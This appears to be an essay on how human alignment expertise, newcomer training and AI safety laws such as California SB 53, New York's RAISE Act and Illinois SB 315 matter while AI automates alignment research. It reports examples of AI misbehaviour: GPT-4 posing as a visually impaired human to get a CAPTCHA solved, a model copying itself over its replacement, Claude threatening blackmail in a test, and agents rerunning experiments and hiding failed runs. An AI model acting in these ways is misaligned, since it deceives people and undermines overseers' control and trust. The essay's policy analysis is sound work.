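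The timing of the supervision bottleneck matters more than how long it lasts. If supervision limits AI research for only one year of a ten-year window, human expertise will add little in the other nine, and most of it will have little residual value. But that year is when people first hand research over to AI, and undetected AI errors could then lead them to trust the wrong system. The case for expertise is strongest for people who will be checking work that year.

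### Experienced researchers

A researcher who has five years' experience when the window opens must have started five years earlier. People who start learning on the first day of a ten-year window could reach the same level halfway through, but they would have missed the first decisions about which systems to trust. They would miss less if AI could teach them much faster than they learn now.

The number of experienced people needed during the window depends on how many AIs each person can supervise. In the earlier example, there are 100,000 AI researchers and 1,000 people in the field. If each person can supervise 100 AIs, all 1,000 people are needed. If each can supervise 10,000, only ten are needed, and the other 990 would have little to do as supervisors. Human judgement would still matter in that case, and it would be well worth finding the right ten people, because each would influence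 a tenth of all the research.

Their experience may also be the wrong kind. A researcher who learned to spot human mistakes in 2022 may miss an agent that repeats a training run until it gets a good result by chance. Reading what current agents did, including the failed runs they leave out of their write-ups, is probably better preparation than writing another paper the old way. That preparation could also go out of date, since each new model may fail differently. On the other hand, researchers who only supervise may stop practising and gradually lose the judgement that made them useful. If Christiano and Wentworth are right that people learn to judge research by doing it, supervisors should keep doing some of it by hand even after AI could do it faster.

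### Newcomers

The case for training new people is weaker. An argument from June 2025 assumes that an AI can be built that does alignment research safely, and on a scale that makes human efforts obsolete. If so, people can help most by making sure that AI companies build it, use it for alignment research and apply its solution before they build something they can't stop. Few people would be needed to manage fleets of AI researchers, and they shouldn't be beginners. If such an AI were a day away, it would be pointless to run that summer's session of MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The argument comes with the caveats that such an AI probably wasn't a day away, and that people might usefully work beside the machines for anything from weeks to years.

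The value of training a new alignment researcher depends heavily on when AI takes over the research. Suppose a newcomer trains for six months, uses up a month of an experienced researcher's time, and then does half as much work as that researcher. The newcomer's work makes up for that month eight months after training starts. Training is therefore a small net loss if AI takes over after seven months, but a net gain of five researcher-months if it takes over after 18. Someone who began in June 2025 has now had 18 months, and Epoch's results suggest that people still have useful work to do. Training would have lost its value if the AI had arrived soon, but anyone who stayed away in 2025 for that reason would have given up too early.

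In a long window, though, AI would redo the work of those five researcher-months almost immediately. Any lasting gain would have to come from newcomers who become good judges of research before the window opens, or who influence decisions during it. Ord valued early training because it improves a researcher's work for longer, and early recruitment because it makes the field grow, but neither is worth much if the later work no longer needs people.

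Employers are still hiring researchers. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) advertised for researchers and senior researchers to lead new projects. The October issue, which announced that AI couldn't yet do Epoch's work, also said that the organisation was still growing and had openings in research, design, product and media. For a job testing AI on practical tasks, Epoch AI wanted someone who would run careful experiments and form an independent view of what AI can do, separating practical abilities from hype. The new employee might also automate parts of the job, according to the advertisement.

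This is only one employer, and it studies a subject in which interest is growing. Hiring also reflects what an organisation needs now, and it would be rational to hire someone for a job that will last two years. In March 2026, David Africa gave advice consistent with Epoch's advertisement, recommending against hiring people mainly to carry out well-specified engineering. A newcomer whose main skill is implementing other people's ideas is already competing with AI.

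Many people also learned the other skills by doing that kind of work. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it the automated AI research intern he had wanted. If AI does the intern's work, employers have less reason to take on human interns, and in a few years there may be fewer people with enough experience to supervise. Organisations that want human supervisors later may have to pay for training that produces little research. Trainees could predict the results of experiments before agents run them, look for planted errors, and repeat by hand a few results that an AI has reported.

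Newcomers also need a way to tell when it is too late to start. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5, which would let people track the change over time. The average rating would be a poor guide, though. If AI fully automated all but five tasks, the average would be high, but those five could still keep a research team busy. Better signs would be whether AI is improving at the remaining tasks and whether newcomers can learn them without first doing the automated ones.

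## Institutions and safety norms

While AIs do alignment research, someone will have to decide what they work on and whether the evidence is good enough to deploy the next model. Company policies, laws, independent auditors and shared expectations about responsible behaviour influence those decisions. If this period is long, these institutions and norms may keep more of their value than papers or code will. They take calendar time to build because people have to agree to them and learn to trust them. Developers will need some of them from the start, and early choices are hard to undo once companies and governments rely on them.

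Most alignment researchers don't write laws or company policies, so their work deserves credit here only for how much it helps the people who do.

### Deciding how much AI labour goes to alignment

Cotra fears that a company might put only 100 of its 100,000 AI researchers on safety. That would be a management decision, and a better training method wouldn't change it. She told 80,000 Hours that such a decision is a more likely cause of failure than alignment turning out to be extremely hard.

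Companies haven't said how much of their AI labour will go to safety. Most of their human researchers now work on making models more capable, which is some evidence that most of their AI labour will be used the same way. A small share of AI labour might still be enough for safety if alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research does, but nobody knows whether it will.

A government could require companies to spend half of their computing power on safety. Cotra doubts this would be easy to write into law, because someone would have to define safety research and then check what each team was doing. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. She thinks enforcement would require regulators with far more technical knowledge than governments now have. The companies could instead agree to spend half, but she expects such a contract to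 raise antitrust problems.

Cotra would like companies to report how much human labour, AI computing and fine-tuning effort they devote to safety and how much to capabilities. She also wants to know what fraction of changes to a company's code AI has both written and reviewed, since this shows how much authority the company has handed over to AI. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such figures secret, but she prefers publication to confidential reports because she doubts that a government office of 10 or even 50 people could interpret the evidence quickly and persuade everyone else to act on it.

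Her advice to specialise now in whatever AI will be worst at when the window opens seems to apply to this kind of work. Developers can train an AI to write convincing policy papers by having people rate the drafts, but training one to carry out a year-long plan involving thousands of people is much harder. AI may therefore be able to draft an excellent audit standard well before it can get a legislature and five competing companies to adopt one.

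### Which decisions can wait for better AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) examine a broader version of the long-window argument, which a sceptic might make: people should work only on alignment and leave every other problem to aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For instance, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand helps only until then.

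They give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

- A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. People could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and they would then control the more capable AI that came later.
- Early agreements set precedents. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged.
- Some processes have fixed schedules. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually stay in office for years.
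- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but whoever has already won has no reason to share.

The last reason may also apply to AI companies. Rivals that don't know which of them will lead could agree that the leader must devote a fixed share of its AI labour to alignment. A company that is already ahead would be agreeing to restrict only itself. Antitrust law would still be an obstacle, so the companies would probably need a government's help.

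The third reason depends more on the length of the window. MacAskill and Moorhouse are mostly concerned with a century of technological progress in a decade, which they compare to living through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A deliberate slowdown would give people more time to think, but it wouldn't reopen a bargain that one side no longer needs or remove someone who had already seized power.

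### From an experiment to a law

The clearest case of technical safety work contributing to an institution begins with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, researchers at ARC, Paul Christiano's nonprofit, tested whether it could act on its own. In one test, the model tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots off a website, and claimed to be a human with poor eyesight. OpenAI described the episode in the model's system card, which reports its abilities and risks.

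Companies then built policies around such tests. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, published a general outline for such policies the same month. These policies state which capabilities would be dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own versions. Outside researchers supplied some of the tests. Cotra says that a funding call she ran in late 2023 paid for Cybench, a hacking benchmark that many standard evaluations now include.

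California first tried to turn such practices into law in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and then asked a group of experts for a report. The report came out in June 2025, and Newsom signed a much lighter law, SB 53, that September (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

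*SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, shows what evidence lawmakers had. Its passage on losing control of AI gives five examples of models behaving in ways that nobody wanted. They include GPT-4's attempt to hire a person, an experiment in which a model due for replacement tried to copy itself over its successor, and an Anthropic test in which Claude threatened to blackmail an engineer. All five came from people building or testing AI systems, and several came from safety researchers who were looking for this behaviour.

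Companies' existing practices also shaped what the law requires. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. A system card can satisfy the second requirement. Anthropic wrote to the legislature that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many competitors already followed. The findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also describe voluntary safety frameworks as an established industry practice.

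One clause could hardly have existed without alignment research. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Its drafters evidently knew that researchers provoke deception to study it, and didn't want every such experiment to have to be reported.

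New York's and Illinois's AI safety laws closely follow California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that much of New York's text was replaced with California's during the final negotiations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modelled in significant part on the other two.

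| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from January 2028 |

To satisfy the bill's opponents, California had dropped a plan for audits starting in 2030. Illinois revived the idea with an earlier date. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires auditors to have experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Auditors may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make their pay depend on the result. These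 audits will need trained safety researchers whether or not AI does most of the research by 2028.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three. A later researcher could repeat most of the experiments in California's analysis in an afternoon. The experiments would then have almost no value as findings but would already have helped produce a law.

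### Commitments that companies loosened

OpenAI once made the kind of numerical promise that Cotra would like to see. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team and said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work over the next four years. The team's first goal was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received the promised share.

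Anthropic has also loosened its policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. This matters more than an ordinary policy change because Anthropic's framework was the first of its kind, and other companies and lawmakers had treated it as a model.

Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 suggest that some of the people closest to these policies have lost confidence in them. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, he said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that the new laws rely on. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Two departures are weak evidence of how most employees feel,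 since satisfied employees rarely announce it.

Researchers can enforce a norm by resigning publicly, because companies need skilled researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers could collectively refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines. They warn that researchers will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs. During a long period of safe automated research, a company could replace a team that resigned in protest with more copies of an AI. Researchers who want to use their bargaining power to secure lasting rules therefore have to do so before automation goes much further.

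So far, safety norms seem to survive competition when they are easy to follow. Companies still publish frameworks and system cards, and Anthropic let METR review its risk report in October, though Anthropic could have vetoed the result. Companies would fall behind their competitors if they kept promises to give up computing power or stop development, and those promises have weakened.

Laws can protect the less demanding norms. One of Anthropic's arguments for SB 53 was that, without it, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. But the law doesn't fix what developers have to promise in their frameworks. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its framework, the law also gives companies a small reason to promise less.

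The fines are also low. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have to publish a framework. New York's lawmakers originally approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final law reduced these to $1 million and $3 million. Bad publicity will probably matter more to companies than the fines.

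### Whether the laws needed the research

Much of SB 53 could have passed without any alignment research. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections exist in many industries, and the expert report behind the bill cited tobacco companies' concealment of their research as an argument for disclosure. The bill's sponsors were advocacy groups. Some of the scientific evidence also came from outside alignment research. For example, drug discovery researchers had shown that an AI system could suggest 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours.

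A citation in a committee analysis also doesn't show that the cited work changed anyone's vote. Before the September analysis, the state Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0 and the same Assembly committee had approved it 10 to 0. Newsom's call for evidence might have been a polite way to reject a bill he disliked for other reasons. He also objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, yet the law he signed a year later puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

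Technical work probably affected what the laws cover more than whether they passed. Without it, lawmakers might well still have required companies to report accidents and disclose what they knew about misuse. But they would probably have had much less reason to require companies to assess whether a model could get around its overseers inside the company. Even in 2025, the committee noted that experts disagreed considerably about this risk, partly because the evidence was limited. But researchers had given lawmakers examples to discuss, and companies had working procedures for lawmakers to copy.

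Technical organisations also put their reputations behind the bill. Its registered supporters included Redwood Research, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Anthropic. An advocacy group could have made the same arguments, but lawmakers had less reason to think it knew how the models worked.

This is good evidence that some technical research mattered, but weak evidence that the next paper will. Most of the influence came from a handful of vivid demonstrations and a few people who turned evaluations into company policies. Hundreds of other alignment papers contributed little or nothing to these laws. Researchers who want this kind of influence should probably choose experiments that would change a policymaker's mind, and explain them well, rather than try to raise a benchmark score.

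### Whether institutions can wait for the window

A long window would leave time to build institutions. Illinois's audit requirement starts in January 2028, a little over four years after Anthropic's first policy in September 2023. A ten-year window has room for two such sequences in a row, and the people drafting the rules would know much more about the systems they were regulating. Lawmakers could also get expert advice from AI at almost no cost.

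A two-year window would be too short, even with that help. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed it in December and signed an amended version the following March, and that it takes effect in January 2027. AI could have shortened the drafting, but negotiation, legislative sessions and time for companies to prepare took up much of those 18 months. Byrnes's point that people are slow to accept new ideas applies to lawmakers too.

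The more serious problem is that the window may be long only because institutions already exist. Cotra would like to stretch one dangerous year into ten or more, which would take widespread agreement. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a similar proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, under which roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development would give people time to solve alignment. People would need to agree before such a slowdown began, at least on what would trigger it and how to check that everyone was complying. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as AI doing half of machine-learning researchers' work, because a series of modest advances might never seem alarming enough to act on.

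Many other institutions could wait. For example, SB 53 also calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, and delaying the cluster by a few years would do little lasting harm if the window is long. Early work on institutions is most valuable when it helps bring about the window or influences how much AI labour goes to alignment at the start, and general AI policy work doesn't necessarily do either.

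### When early rules stop fitting

Rules written before the window may also suit the systems inside it badly. All three states define a frontier model, the kind of advanced model their laws cover, as one that took more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train. SB 1047 had used the same number in 2024. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that needed $10^{26}$ operations today would need

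$$10^{26}\times3^{-n}$$

after $n$ years. After three years that is about $4\times10^{24}$, and after ten it is less than $2\times10^{21}$, or about one sixty-thousandth of the legal threshold. The largest companies would probably still train some models above the line, but other developers could build equally dangerous ones that fell outside the law. Progress in efficiency might slow down in a deliberately long window, but it would have to slow a great deal to solve the problem.

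California's lawmakers knew about this risk. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general change which developers it covered, but the final version only requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions each year, starting in 2027. Those definitions take effect only if the legislature acts on them. The expert report had recommended a way to replace the measures as well as adjust the numbers, because computing power might stop being a good guide to danger.

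The Illinois audits have a similar weakness. Under the Senate's text, auditors report on whether a developer has complied with the law and recommend improvements, but a company with an unambitious framework could pass every year. If most alignment research becomes automated, auditors might check that people had signed off on each risk assessment without asking whether those people understood the AI's work. The audit could then make people more confident than the evidence justified, as Newsom feared SB 1047 would by giving the public "a false sense of security".

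Bad early rules do harm, but so far lawmakers have changed these AI laws fairly easily. New York amended its law three months after the governor signed it, and Illinois added the audits that California had abandoned. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that Newsom presented his state's law as a blueprint for others. A flawed law can spread as quickly as a good one. The computing threshold did spread, even though the experts advising California had warned against relying on a single measure.

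Technical researchers can help correct the definition. California's technology department has to consult academics, companies and the open-source community before making its recommendations. An experiment showing that a model trained with a tenth of the threshold's computing power can escape its monitors would be strong evidence for a different definition. If AI can safely do alignment research for a long time, it could run that experiment many times, but the first recommendations are due by January 2027.
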